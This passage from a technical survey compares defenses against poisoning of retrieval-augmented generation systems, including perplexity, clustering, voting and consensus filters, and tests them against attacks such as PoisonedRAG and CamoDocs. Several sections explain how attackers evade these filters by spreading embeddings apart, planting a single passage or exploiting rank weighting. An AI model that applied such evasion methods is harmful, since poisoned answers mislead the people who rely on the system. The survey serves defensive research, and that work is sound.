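Averaging over the whole passage can hide a short strange string even without repetition. If a passage has 190 ordinary tokens with a surprise of 3 nats each and 10 inserted ones at 9 nats, the average is 3.3 nats, which raises the perplexity only from 20 to 27. A windowed filter avoids this by computing perplexity over short stretches and using the highest value as the suspicion score. A window covering just the inserted string would have a perplexity of about 8,100. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses ten-token windows and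 flags a text if any window exceeds the threshold, though it applies the filter to language models' answers, not to retrieved passages.

Windows also undo the benefit an attacker gets from repetition, because the first copy keeps its high score. But they raise the risk of false positives, because a long clean passage contains many windows and one unusual name or formula may be enough to push a window over the threshold. Windows do not help against text that is fluent throughout. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov state that their documents contain none of the high-perplexity stretches that other attacks need, but they did not report a test with a windowed filter.

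Kim and colleagues developed a more selective method, Gradient-based Masked Token Probability (GMTP). It examines only the tokens that matter most for retrieval, on the reasoning that an attacker who optimizes a passage has to leave traces there. For each token $t$ with embedding $e_t$ in a document $d$, it computes how strongly that token affects the similarity to the question $q$:

$$g_t = \big\| \nabla_{e_t}\, \text{Sim}\big(f_Q(q), f_T(d)\big) \big\|_2$$

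GMTP takes up to ten tokens with the largest values. It hides each one in turn and has BERT, a small model trained to fill in missing words, estimate the probability of the original token. The average of the five lowest probabilities is the passage's P-score. If the P-score falls below a threshold $\tau$, GMTP removes the passage. The threshold is one tenth of the average P-score of documents known to be relevant to $K = 1{,}000$ sample questions:

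$$\tau = 0.1 \times \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{P-score}_i$$

This filter removed between 99.9% and 100% of the poisoned passages from all three attacks, including adversarial decoding. The average P-score was at most 0.06% for poisoned passages and at least 13% for clean ones. Even when an attacker selects for natural wording, a poisoned passage apparently still needs a few out-of-place words to be similar enough to the query. GMTP reduced the white-box PoisonedRAG attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 80% to 3.5%.

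The filter also removed some useful passages. On MS-MARCO without an attack, a standard measure of how well relevant documents rank in the top ten fell from 0.171 to between 0.114 and 0.132, depending on the run. Using fewer than five tokens for the P-score made this worse, because relevant documents also contain a few rare but important words.

None of the three attacks in this comparison targeted GMTP. Adversarial decoding adapts to readability filters, and it failed to transfer to GMTP. An attacker who knew about GMTP could add the P-score to the search as another requirement. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GMTP may miss naturally written false information, which they did not test, but they argue that an attacker who writes such text cannot be sure it will be retrieved.

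That argument is weaker than it sounds. On HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG's false text was retrieved without any added text to raise its similarity score. When Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues left out the question at the start of each DEJA document, the remaining prose still reached the top five for 71% of the HotpotQA targets. Such passages match the question because they use ordinary words about the topic, which BERT should predict easily from context.

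### What the filter is still good for

A perplexity filter still removes garbled text and the output of unmodified gradient attacks, and it takes little compute. It also limits the options of attackers who try to pass it. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov cite a 2020 study of attacks on text classifiers whose success rate fell by more than 70% once they had to be grammatical and keep the original meaning. These constraints limit a RAG attacker less, because a RAG attacker has no original text to preserve.

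The filter is more useful as a first check than as the final decision. Jain and colleagues saw potential value in it where the system passes high-perplexity prompts to other defenses instead of discarding them, or uses them to help identify malicious users. The same applies to retrieved passages. Suppose that one of ten passages comes from adversarial decoding and the filter has the error rates that Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov measured. On average it would flag 0.8 poisoned passages and 1.5 clean ones, so most flagged passages would be clean. Deleting them all would remove good evidence, whereas sending them to a slower check of their claims would mainly add delay. Passages that the filter does not flag need the same check, because low perplexity does not show that their claims are true.

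## Filters that look for clusters of similar passages

A clustering filter compares the retrieved passages with one another, whereas a perplexity filter scores each passage on its own. Passages that an attacker plants for the same question are usually more alike than legitimate ones, so the filter groups passages by their embeddings and removes any group that is unusually tight. It can do this without calling a language model, so it takes little compute.

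### Why poisoned passages lie close together

An attacker who wants to fill the top-k results writes every passage to support the same false answer to the same question. The passages therefore share a topic, names and a claim, and the attacker usually generates them all with the same language model. In PoisonedRAG, each passage also begins with the question.

Retrieval adds a geometric reason. Let $x_1, \dots, x_\beta$ be the embeddings of $\beta$ poisoned passages, $c$ their average, or centroid, and $q$ the embedding of the question. Jung and colleagues use the identity

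$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{j=1}^{\beta}\|x_j - q\|^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{j=1}^{\beta}\|x_j - c\|^2 \;+\; \|c - q\|^2$$

The left side measures how far the passages lie from the question, and the first term on the right measures how far they spread around their centre. The last term cannot be negative, so the spread cannot exceed the distance to the question. An attacker who moves the passages closer to the question to improve their rank therefore also lowers the limit on how much they can differ from one another.

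The identity applies to benign passages too, but they were written for other purposes and match the question only in part, so they are further from it and can lie in different directions. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) reports an average cosine similarity on MS-MARCO of 0.976 among poisoned passages and 0.309 among benign ones. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines 900 attacked questions across three attacks and three datasets. In 896 of them, the poisoned passages were closer to one another than to the benign ones, and in 862 a clustering algorithm put all the poisoned passages in one cluster.

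The gap can be much narrower than in the first pair of figures. Jiao and colleagues report average distances on MS-MARCO that correspond to similarities of roughly 0.93 among PoisonedRAG's black-box passages and 0.77 among clean ones. The two teams used different encoders and chose their clean passages differently. A similarity threshold that separates poisoned from clean passages under one encoder may therefore fail under another.

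### Finding the group and removing it

*TrustRAG* (2025) introduced a filter whose first stage divides the retrieved passages into two groups with k-means, a clustering algorithm. K-means places two centres among the passages' embeddings, assigns each passage to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its passages, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It produces two groups even when there is no attack, so the filter removes a group only if its passages are too similar to one another, by default if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.88. To avoid removing clean passages that merely share a topic, the filter also compares the passages' wording with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common.

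A second stage checks the remaining passages against the knowledge the model learned in training. With both stages and Llama 3.1 8B as the answering model, *TrustRAG* reports attack success rates of 2% to 7% in six tests, compared with 93% to 99% without the defense.

RAGDefender, the filter that Kim, Lee and Koo propose, first estimates how many of the retrieved passages are poisoned and then decides which ones. For questions that a single passage can answer, it uses agglomerative clustering, which treats every passage as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest, here until two clusters remain. Cluster size alone doesn't show which one is poisoned, because the attacker may have planted a few passages or enough to outnumber the clean ones. RAGDefender therefore picks the five most important terms in the retrieved set, using a weight that favours words frequent in a passage but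 rare across the others. It then counts the passages that contain more than half of those terms. If $|R|$ is the number of retrieved passages, $n_{\min}$ the size of the smaller cluster and $N_{\text{terms}}$ that count, the estimated number of poisoned passages is

$$N_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} n_{\min} & \text{if } N_{\text{terms}} \le |R|/2 \\ |R| - n_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

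The second step computes the similarity of every pair of passages and keeps only the closest pairs, as many as $N_{\text{adv}}$ passages can form among themselves. Each passage scores the sum of its squared similarities within those pairs:

$$f_i = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{closest pairs}} \text{sim}(r_i, r_j)^2$$

(A negative similarity counts as a deduction.) RAGDefender removes the $N_{\text{adv}}$ passages with the highest scores.

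Suppose the retriever returns three poisoned passages with pairwise similarities of 0.95 and two clean ones that are much less similar to any other passage. The clusters have three and two members. If the three poisoned passages contain most of the key terms, they are more than half of the five passages, so $N_{\text{adv}}$ is 3. Three passages form three pairs, and the three closest pairs are those between poisoned passages. Each poisoned passage appears in two of these pairs and scores about 1.8, while the clean passages score zero.

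HotpotQA's questions need facts from several passages, so the legitimate evidence for them is more varied. For such questions, RAGDefender replaces clustering with a count of the passages whose mean and median similarity to the others both exceed the overall level.

The two steps depend on each other. On Natural Questions, with six poisoned passages for every clean one, the attack succeeded 34% of the time against the first step alone, 52% against the second alone and 5% against both, averaged over six models. In a test with 20 poisoned and five clean passages, the filter caught 94% of the poisoned ones. On average it estimated that 21.4 passages were poisoned, which implies that it also removed two or three of the five clean ones.

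A cluster always has at least one member, so for single-passage questions $N_{\text{adv}}$ is never zero and RAGDefender always deletes at least one passage, even when there is no attack. Kim, Lee and Koo found that on Natural Questions without an attack, this lowered accuracy by 2% with Gemini and did not measurably change it with the other models.

### Spreading the passages out

An attacker who knows about these filters can try to make the malicious passages less similar to each other. CamoDocs leaves the question out of its passages because including it would make them more alike. A language model writes honest texts relevant to the question and separate texts that support the false answer. The attacker cuts both into pieces and joins each false piece to an honest one. The honest piece adds relevant material, and the attacker can change its words without weakening the false claim.

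The attacker then replaces words in the honest pieces to increase the mean distance of their embeddings from their centroid:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{j=1}^{\beta}\|e_j - c\|, \qquad c = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{j=1}^{\beta} e_j$$

Here $e_j$ is the embedding of the $j$-th honest piece. As in HotFlip, the attacker uses a gradient to find candidate replacements, but the objective now rewards words that push the pieces apart. A coherence filter then uses GPT-2 to discard the least fluent candidates, and the attacker chooses one of the rest.

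CamoDocs targets the signal that clustering filters use, but it does not optimize against any particular filter. The attacker computes $\mathcal{L}$ on a substitute encoder and never sees the filter's decisions. The results therefore give a lower bound on what an attacker with more access could achieve.

Jung and colleagues planted ten passages per question, retrieved five and tested seven defenses. They used a language model to judge whether each attack succeeded, and its judgments matched those of human annotators 93% of the time in a check on 100 questions. The table gives the attack success rate on HotpotQA with two commercial models.

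| Defense | What it does | GPT-5.4-mini: PoisonedRAG | GPT-5.4-mini: CamoDocs | Claude Haiku 4.5: PoisonedRAG | Claude Haiku 4.5: CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query detection | Removes passages that contain the question | 9.2% | 75.5% | 1.9% | 72.2% |
| Divide-and-Vote | Takes a majority vote over answers from single passages | 60.4% | 69.4% | 56.5% | 63.7% |
| RobustRAG | Combines keywords from those answers | 52.4% | 61.3% | 47.3% | 56.2% |
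| Isolation Forest | Removes the two most unusual embeddings | 62.2% | 75.7% | 61.2% | 72.2% |
| LLM filter | Asks a model whether each passage is legitimate | 62.8% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 67.7% |
| Reranking | Scores 100 candidates again and keeps five | 61.3% | 56.8% | 62.5% | 45.3% |
| TrustRAG | Removes tight groups, then checks against the model's knowledge | 5.6% | 23.9% | 3.7% | 8.3% |
| Average | | 44.84% | 61.80% | 42.59% | 55.09% |

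The high averages come mostly from defenses that don't look for tight groups. In a similar HotpotQA test with Llama 3.1 8B, about 94% of the retrieved passages were poisoned before filtering. Isolation Forest removes the passages that differ most from the rest, which in such a set are likely to be the clean ones. TrustRAG remained the strongest defense, although CamoDocs succeeded against it about four times as often as PoisonedRAG did on GPT-5.4-mini and about twice as often on Claude Haiku 4.5.

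HotpotQA also favours the attack. On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, with three open models, CamoDocs averaged 25% to 35% over the seven defenses, below PoisonedRAG's 42% to 46%. Leaving out the question probably kept some of its texts out of the top five on these two datasets, as it did with PoisonedRAG's false texts. Against TrustRAG on Natural Questions, CamoDocs gained only three to four percentage points over PoisonedRAG.

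Where the attack worked, dispersion was the main reason. On HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 8B, false texts alone succeeded against TrustRAG 8.7% of the time. Adding the honest texts and cutting both into pieces raised this to 11.5%, and optimizing $\mathcal{L}$ raised it to 28.7%. Random word replacement reached only 16.3%. Under TrustRAG's own encoder, the optimized passages had an average similarity of 0.84, below the 0.88 threshold, while the randomly altered ones averaged 0.90, above it. This comparison is rough because TrustRAG applies the threshold to clusters of retrieved passages rather than to all ten at once, but it is consistent with the difference in success rates.

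Planting 25 passages per question instead of ten lowered the attack's success rate against TrustRAG from 29.1% to 19.0%. Jung and colleagues attribute this to a denser cluster. The retriever selected from more passages, so the five it ranked highest were probably closer together.

Replacing k-means with DBSCAN did not help TrustRAG against CamoDocs. DBSCAN forms a cluster only where enough points lie within a set radius, and it treats the rest as noise. In TrustRAG, it labelled at least 94% of the passages as noise at every radius tested, and the attack succeeded 37% to 39% of the time. DBSCAN also did badly in RAGDefender, even though the attacker did not try to spread the passages out. The average attack success rate there was 44% with DBSCAN and 6% with agglomerative clustering.

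### The traces that dispersion leaves

The words that separate the embeddings also make the text strange. Under GPT-2, CamoDocs passages had a mean perplexity of 739 without the coherence filter and 401 with it. For comparison, the clean financial documents that Chang and colleagues scored with GPT-2 averaged 47. Escaping a clustering filter this way therefore makes the passages easier for a perplexity filter to detect.

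Jung and colleagues tried a perplexity filter, and the attack still succeeded 75.9% of the time. However, to avoid false positives, they set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any clean passage retrieved. That was a log-perplexity of 9.93, so the filter removed only passages with a perplexity above about 20,500, and a single odd clean passage had in effect disabled it. A threshold that also removed the 1% of clean passages with the highest perplexity might have caught many more poisoned ones.

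A windowed filter would have a further advantage because the strange words are concentrated in one half of the passage. The attacker makes 30 replacements in an honest piece of roughly 50 words and leaves the false piece unchanged. The attacker also uses GPT-2 to choose the replacements, and a different scoring model might rate them as less natural.

The two signals may conflict only mildly, though. The attack succeeded against TrustRAG 28.7% of the time without the coherence filter and 29.1% with it. The attacker may therefore be able to require more fluent replacements before the passages start to cluster again.

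### When honest passages agree

TrustRAG resists attacks, but it also deletes good evidence, and older benchmarks show only part of the resulting harm. Llama 3.1 8B can answer 37% of the HotpotQA questions without any retrieved passages, so deleting good evidence does limited harm there. Jung and colleagues repeated the test on NeoQA, a benchmark of questions about invented news events that the model cannot know from training.

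| | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without retrieval | 3.28% | 37.20% |
| Accuracy with retrieval, no defense | 29.13% | 49.10% |
| Retrieved passages removed by TrustRAG, no attack | 91.48% | 12.78% |
| Accuracy with TrustRAG, no attack | 5.79% | 43.70% |
| Accuracy with TrustRAG, under CamoDocs | 9.08% | 33.80% |
| Attack success rate with TrustRAG, under CamoDocs | 23.25% | 29.10% |

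On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed more than 90% of passages when there was no attack, and accuracy fell from 29.13% to 5.79%, close to the level without retrieval. The collection has only 1,440 articles, all written by a language model about twelve fictional storylines. Articles retrieved for the same question are therefore likely to describe the same events in similar terms, and TrustRAG treats such similarity as a sign of poisoning. The problem would probably be smaller in a large, mixed collection, but it could also occur with news-agency reports or successive versions of a manual.

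Changing the similarity threshold did not solve the problem. At 0.99, the most permissive setting tested, TrustRAG still removed 64% of the passages, and accuracy reached only 12.6%. Few groups of distinct articles should be that similar, so the knowledge check may account for some of the removals. The figures combine the clustering filter and the knowledge check, so they do not show how much each removed.

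GuardRAG is designed to delete less. It retrieves ten passages instead of five and drops near-copies. Its agglomerative clustering has no fixed number of clusters, and the spacing of the passages determines when merging stops. The filter lists each passage's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts the distances and sets the threshold in the middle of the largest gap. In one example, the five poisoned passages had distances between 0.32 and 0.36 and the next passage had 0.61, so merging stopped at 0.49 with the poisoned passages in one cluster. If the threshold would exceed about 0.70, the filter merges nothing. It then scores each cluster $C_i$ that has at least three passages:

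$$S_i = \cos(q, \mu_i) \cdot \log(|C_i| + 1) \cdot \frac{1}{\sigma_i + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the cluster's centroid, $\sigma_i$ is the average distance of its members from the centroid, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A large, compact cluster close to the question gets a high score, and GuardRAG removes the highest-scoring cluster. Against PoisonedRAG's black-box passages, GuardRAG kept the attack's average success rate over six models at 8% or less on each of the three usual benchmarks.

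GuardRAG cannot reliably distinguish coordinated passages from ones that agree independently. One test question asks which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. The largest gap put the threshold at 0.697, just under the cap, and nine of the ten passages merged into one cluster. GuardRAG deleted all nine, including four that gave the correct county. The remaining passage was irrelevant, but the model still answered correctly, presumably from parametric knowledge. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to the collection, without any attack, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%.

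### How strong were the adaptive attackers?

Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG against two attackers who knew about it. The first attacker divided five poisoned passages into semantically different groups of three and two. GuardRAG reduced this attack's success rate from 76% to 6%. The second generated 15 candidate passages and used feedback from the defense to select five that were less concentrated but still ranked well. GuardRAG reduced this attack's success rate from 77% to 23% and removed 72% of the retrieved poisoned passages.

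The diversified attack was weak. GuardRAG deletes only one cluster per question, yet it removed 99% of the poisoned passages. The two groups, though worded differently, must therefore nearly always have had embeddings close enough to form one cluster.

The second attacker is more informative because it used the filter's output. But it only chose five passages from 15 finished ones, which allows 3,003 combinations, few enough to try them all. It did not rewrite any passage to move its embedding. GuardRAG's minimum cluster size also gives an attacker a simple goal, because the clustering step removes nothing from a poisoned set if no three of its passages end up in the same cluster. An attacker who rewrote passages to achieve this could plausibly do better than 23%.

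Kim, Lee and Koo tested RAGDefender on MS-MARCO with twice as many poisoned passages as clean ones. An attacker who tried to minimize the similarity among the poisoned passages succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 97% without the defense. Attackers succeeded 12% of the time when they substituted synonyms, 8% when they paraphrased sentences, 13% when they used a mixture of methods and 5% when they tried to manipulate the relationships between embeddings.

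At the same ratio, ordinary PoisonedRAG passages had succeeded between 4% and 10% of the time, depending on the model. The adaptive attacks therefore gained little, and some may have gained nothing. This could mean that RAGDefender is robust, or that the attacks barely changed the embeddings. Synonyms and paraphrases preserve meaning, so they should do little to separate passages whose average similarity starts at 0.976. Kim, Lee and Koo describe these attackers only briefly and leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

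Both filters have withstood a first adaptive attack, but so did the most resistant of the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner later broke. CamoDocs would be an obvious second attack to try because it moves the embeddings directly, but the seven defenses Jung and colleagues tested it against did not include RAGDefender or GuardRAG.

### One passage leaves no cluster

An attacker can also avoid these filters by planting only one passage. K-means will group it with clean passages or put it in a group by itself, where there is no other passage to compare it with. GuardRAG ignores any cluster with fewer than three members, and Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the signal may be too weak when the retriever returns few poisoned passages.

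RAGDefender can remove the wrong passage. If it correctly estimates that one passage is poisoned, it considers only the most similar pair of passages and deletes one of them. The poisoned passage is in that pair only if it resembles some clean passage more than any two clean passages resemble each other. Otherwise, the filter deletes a clean passage and keeps the poisoned one. When RAGDefender's multi-passage form was tested on HotpotQA with Vicuna-7B, a single planted passage succeeded 20% of the time, as often as when the attacker planted as many passages as there were clean ones.

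An attacker who injects only one passage gives up the advantage of numbers, because that passage has to change the model's answer despite any clean passages retrieved with it. CorruptRAG, the attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, still did better against TrustRAG with one passage per question than with ten. It succeeded on 30.0% of the HotpotQA questions with one passage, about as often as CamoDocs did with ten. When Jung and colleagues gave CorruptRAG ten passages per question, its success rate fell to 8.3%.

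## Voting and agreement among retrieved passages

Voting defenses work best against a single poisoned passage, which a clustering filter misses because there are no similar poisoned passages to group it with. These defenses have the language model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately and then combine the answers, so one false passage can corrupt only one of them. In ordinary RAG, the model reads the passages together, so one passage can change how it interprets the others.

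### Isolate, then aggregate

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, turned this idea into a defense called RobustRAG. It divides the $k$ retrieved passages into groups of $\omega$ adjacent passages, with $\omega = 1$ by default. The model answers from each group separately, or replies that it does not know. Each passage belongs to only one group, so $k'$ poisoned passages can corrupt at most $k'$ answers.

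For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG simply counts the answers. Free text is harder to count, because "Paris" and "the capital is Paris" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords and counts how many answers contain each one. If $n$ passages produced an answer, it keeps the keywords whose count is at least

$$\mu = \min(\alpha n,\, \beta)$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 3$ for short answers. The model then answers the question again from an alphabetical list of these keywords, without seeing any passage. A poisoned passage can repeat a word a hundred times and still add only one to its count.

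The other version combines the passages while the model writes. The model computes the probability of every next token separately for each passage. RobustRAG adds up these probabilities and picks the token with the highest total. Each passage can add at most 1 to a token's total. For long answers, the highest total must also exceed the second-highest by more than a set margin $\eta$. Otherwise, RobustRAG uses the token the model would have written without any passages.

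### What the certificate proves

The certificate assumes an attacker who knows the defense, the model, the collection and the question. This attacker can insert up to $k'$ passages with any content at any rank. If $M(r, a)$ scores an answer $r$ against the reference answer $a$, a question has the certified score $\tau$ when

$$M(r', a) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every answer } r' \text{ the system could give under such an attack}$$

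For short questions, the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and certified accuracy is the share of questions with $\tau = 1$.

The proof is simplest for a plain vote. The attacker's $k'$ passages push the $k'$ lowest-ranked clean passages out of the top k, and the others stay. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the votes that these remaining passages give to the leading answer and the runner-up. The attacker can add at most $k'$ votes to the runner-up, so the result is safe if

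$$v_1 - v_2 > k'$$

The second version of RobustRAG applies the same logic to each token, summing probabilities instead of counting votes. For the keyword version, the proof separates out the words that survive whatever the attacker does and the words that can never reach the threshold, so the attacker controls only the remaining words. The model then answers from every combination of the remaining words, and the procedure takes the worst score.

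Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions per dataset, each with ten passages from Google Search, one of them poisoned. RealtimeQA contains questions about recent news. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with PoisonedRAG's attack success rate in brackets.

| Dataset and defense | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PoisonedRAG (ASR) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, none | 61% | 9% (76%) | – |
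| RealtimeQA, keywords | 64% | 64% (11%) | 34% |
| RealtimeQA, token probabilities | 61% | 60% (3%) | 31% |
| Natural Questions, none | 57% | 33% (38%) | – |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 56% | 55% (9%) | 31% |
| Natural Questions, token probabilities | 53% | 51% (5%) | 36% |

On a multiple-choice form of RealtimeQA, where a plain vote suffices, certified accuracy was 69%.

An adaptive attacker might be able to exploit the gap between the last two columns. On RealtimeQA, the keyword version answered 64% of the questions correctly under PoisonedRAG, but the proof covers only 34%. On the other 30%, this static attack failed, but a better one might succeed. Accuracy against the best possible attacker therefore lies somewhere between 34% and 64%.

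The certificate also applies only to a test set, because computing it requires clean passages and the correct answer, and an operator who had both for a live query would not need the defense.

### A vote among ten passages

Suppose the system retrieves $k = 10$ passages and every clean passage contains the correct answer. The correct answer wins the vote nine to one if one passage is poisoned, but loses six to four if six are. The usual summary is that voting works as long as poisoned passages are in the minority.

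That summary assumes that every clean passage produces an answer. Suppose instead that only the three highest-ranked clean passages contain the answer, and the model replies "I don't know" to the other clean ones.

| Poisoned passages | Vote if all clean passages answer | Vote if only three do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 3 | 7 to 3 | 3 to 3 |
| 4 | 6 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| 6 | 4 to 6 | 3 to 6 |

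In the last column, the attacker wins the vote by filling four of the ten places. If one of the three useful passages ranked ninth, two poisoned passages ranked above it would push it out of the top ten and tie the vote at two each.

Three useful passages out of ten is a realistic number. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on average, 26% of the documents retrieved with Google Search for RealtimeQA contained the correct answer word for word, as did 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA. Some of the other documents may have given the answer in different words, but many were truncated search snippets. Xiang and colleagues account for this by requiring that the useful clean passages, rather than all the clean ones, outnumber the poisoned ones.

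RobustRAG's keyword threshold further weakens a small majority of clean answers. With three clean answers and one poisoned one, the number of answers $n$ is 4 and the threshold $\mu$ is 0.8, so every keyword survives, including the attacker's. The final prompt then lists the false answer next to the correct one without their counts. At the settings for short answers, the threshold removes a keyword that occurs once only if at least six passages produce an answer.

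### Removing contradictions

RobustRAG discards most of the text before writing the final answer. Shen and colleagues' ReliabilityRAG uses the separate answers only to decide which passages to trust, then gives the model those passages in full.

ReliabilityRAG first drops the passages from which the model could not answer. A natural language inference model, which estimates whether one statement contradicts another, then compares every pair of remaining answers. ReliabilityRAG builds a graph with one node per passage and links two passages if the inference model gives their answers a contradiction probability of 0.5 or more. It then looks for the largest set of passages with no links between them, known as a maximum independent set. If passages 1, 2 and 4 support one answer and passages 3 and 5 support another, it keeps 1, 2 and 4. When two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with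 the higher-ranked passages.

Keeping whole passages helps most with long answers. When GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies without an attack, a judge model scored ReliabilityRAG 80 out of 100, RobustRAG 61 and an undefended system 81. On RealtimeQA, with one false passage among ten, ReliabilityRAG answered 70% of the questions correctly when that passage ranked first and 76% when it ranked last, compared with 45% and 55% for the undefended system.

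If the inference model never errs and fewer than half of the $k$ retrieved passages are poisoned, the largest consistent set is the set of clean passages. The clean passages agree with each other, so they form a consistent set of more than $k/2$ members. Any consistent set that includes a poisoned passage contains no clean ones, so it has fewer than $k/2$ members.

A second theorem allows errors. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the chance of a false contradiction between two clean answers, $\epsilon_2$ the chance of missing a contradiction between a clean and a poisoned one, and $m$ the number of clean passages. If at most a fifth of the passages are poisoned and

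$$\epsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m}, \qquad \epsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m - 1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

for small constants $\mu$ and $\delta$ (this $\mu$ is unrelated to the keyword threshold), the probability that a poisoned passage enters the chosen set shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. With eight clean passages and $\mu = 1/4$, the limits are about 3% for $\epsilon_1$ and 23% for $\epsilon_2$. The inference model that Shen and colleagues used errs on 9% of an ordinary benchmark and 30% of an adversarial one. Those benchmarks have three labels, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they give little reason to think that the conditions hold.

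The theorem also counts only relevant passages, so with three relevant clean passages and one poisoned one, the poisoned share is a quarter, which exceeds a fifth. The proof also assumes that the inference model's errors are independent. But if an attacker finds a wording that the model fails to flag against one clean answer, the model will probably miss it against the others too, since the clean answers all say much the same thing.

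One experiment suggests that the contradictions are not the only source of protection. Shen and colleagues reversed each of the inference model's verdicts with probability one half, which makes the graph random. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, accuracy under a prompt injection in one passage was still 51% to 55%, compared with 60% to 68% for the intact defense at the first and last positions. A random selection often leaves out a single poisoned passage, but it would exclude all the poisoned passages less often if the attacker planted more.

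### Weighting by rank, and remembering earlier answers

Searching every subset of passages takes exponential time, so ReliabilityRAG uses sampling for larger sets. In the test with $k = 50$, it drew 20 samples of two passages each, had the model answer from each sample, and looked for contradictions among the answers. A passage's sampling weight falls by a tenth with each step down the ranking. If poisoned passages hold a share $\eta$ of the total weight, a sample of two is clean with probability $(1-\eta)^2$. If the final step tolerates poison in up to half of the samples, this probability must exceed one half, so $\eta$ must stay below about 29%.

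The weight of the poisoned passages therefore matters, not their number. The last 20 of 50 ranks carry less than 4% of the weight, and the first four carry about 35%. Accuracy held up well in a test with 40% of the passages poisoned, but the poisoned passages held only the lowest ranks.

Giving more weight to higher-ranked passages may be reasonable for web search, because an attacker must get past the search engine's defenses against manipulation to reach the top result. In a collection ranked by similarity to the question, a high rank is not evidence of reliability. PoisonedRAG writes its passages to rank first, so weighting by rank would favour the attacker. Xiang and colleagues exclude rank from their defense because attackers can manipulate it.

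Chen, Lyu and colleagues, in *RADAR*, replace the search over subsets with a minimum cut, the cheapest way to split a graph into two sides. Here the sides are the passages to keep and the passages to drop. Problems of this kind usually have the form

$$\min_{x}\; \sum_i u_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,|x_i - x_j|$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the system keeps passage $i$ and 0 if it drops it, $u_i$ is the cost of that choice for the passage alone, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty for separating two passages that belong together. Standard algorithms solve this exactly without trying every subset.

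RADAR also adds a memory node, which stores an estimate based on earlier evidence and updates it by Bayesian inference as new evidence arrives. Chen and colleagues designed RADAR for web search, where an attacker can poison content once or keep changing the poisoned content, and report that it outperforms existing defenses in both cases. The memory includes evidence from before the current attack, but it also has to change when the facts change, so a patient attacker might imitate a gradual change.

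### Consensus in a model's internal states

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement without generating separate answers. It uses a second, openly available model as a surrogate encoder. This model encodes the question alone to produce an internal state $h_0$, then encodes the question with each passage $i$ to produce $h_i$. The shift $h_i - h_0$ represents what passage $i$ adds.

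After limiting unusually large shifts, RAGSentinel subtracts their average to remove what all the passages have in common. This leaves a residual $z_i$ for each passage. It then computes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the residuals:

$$c = \arg\min_x \sum_{i=1}^{k} \|x - z_i\|_2$$

Unlike an average, the consensus point $c$ stays near the majority as long as fewer than half of the residuals are false. Each passage's score combines its distance from $c$ with its distance from its nearest neighbours. The model receives only the passages closest to the consensus, at most half of the total.

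A clustering filter removes the tightest group of passages, whereas RAGSentinel keeps the passages nearest the majority. If six of ten retrieved passages were poisoned and nearly identical, the clustering filter would therefore remove them and RAGSentinel would keep them.

RAGSentinel's certificate guarantees that the chosen passages are all clean if three assumptions hold: fewer than half of the passages are poisoned, the clean residuals lie close together around a centre away from zero, and every poisoned residual points in a sufficiently different direction from every clean one. The third assumption depends on the content of the poisoned passages, which the attacker chooses, whereas RobustRAG's guarantee holds whatever those passages contain.

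The second assumption is also demanding. Subtracting the average makes the residuals sum to zero, so with one poisoned passage among ten, the centre of the clean residuals is only a ninth as far from zero as the poisoned residual. Together with the theorem's other conditions, this requires the poisoned residual to be more than eleven times as long as the largest distance between any two clean residuals. Ordinary search results, many of which do not contain the answer, are unlikely to be that uniform. The evidence for RAGSentinel is therefore mainly experimental.

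That evidence is good for a single poisoned passage, where the attack success rate was between 3% and 11% across three models, three datasets and three attacks. With Mistral-7B, the rate stayed below 14% for two PoisonedRAG passages, but with about four or more, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one.

Three adaptive attacks raised the success rate only slightly, from 8% to at most 11% on HotpotQA. These attackers knew the algorithm but had no access to the surrogate encoder, and they selected from finished passages instead of optimizing new ones. The default encoder, BGE-M3, is public, so a real attacker could tune passages against it, which Quan and colleagues did not test.

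### The cost on clean questions

Quan and colleagues also ran RobustRAG, which allows a comparison on HotpotQA's multi-passage questions. The table shows accuracy without an attack.

| Model and dataset | No defense | RobustRAG | RAGSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 71% | 64% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 78% | 67% | 71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 69% | 63% | 63% |
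| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 73% | 57% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 76% | 55% | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 71% | 55% | 69% |

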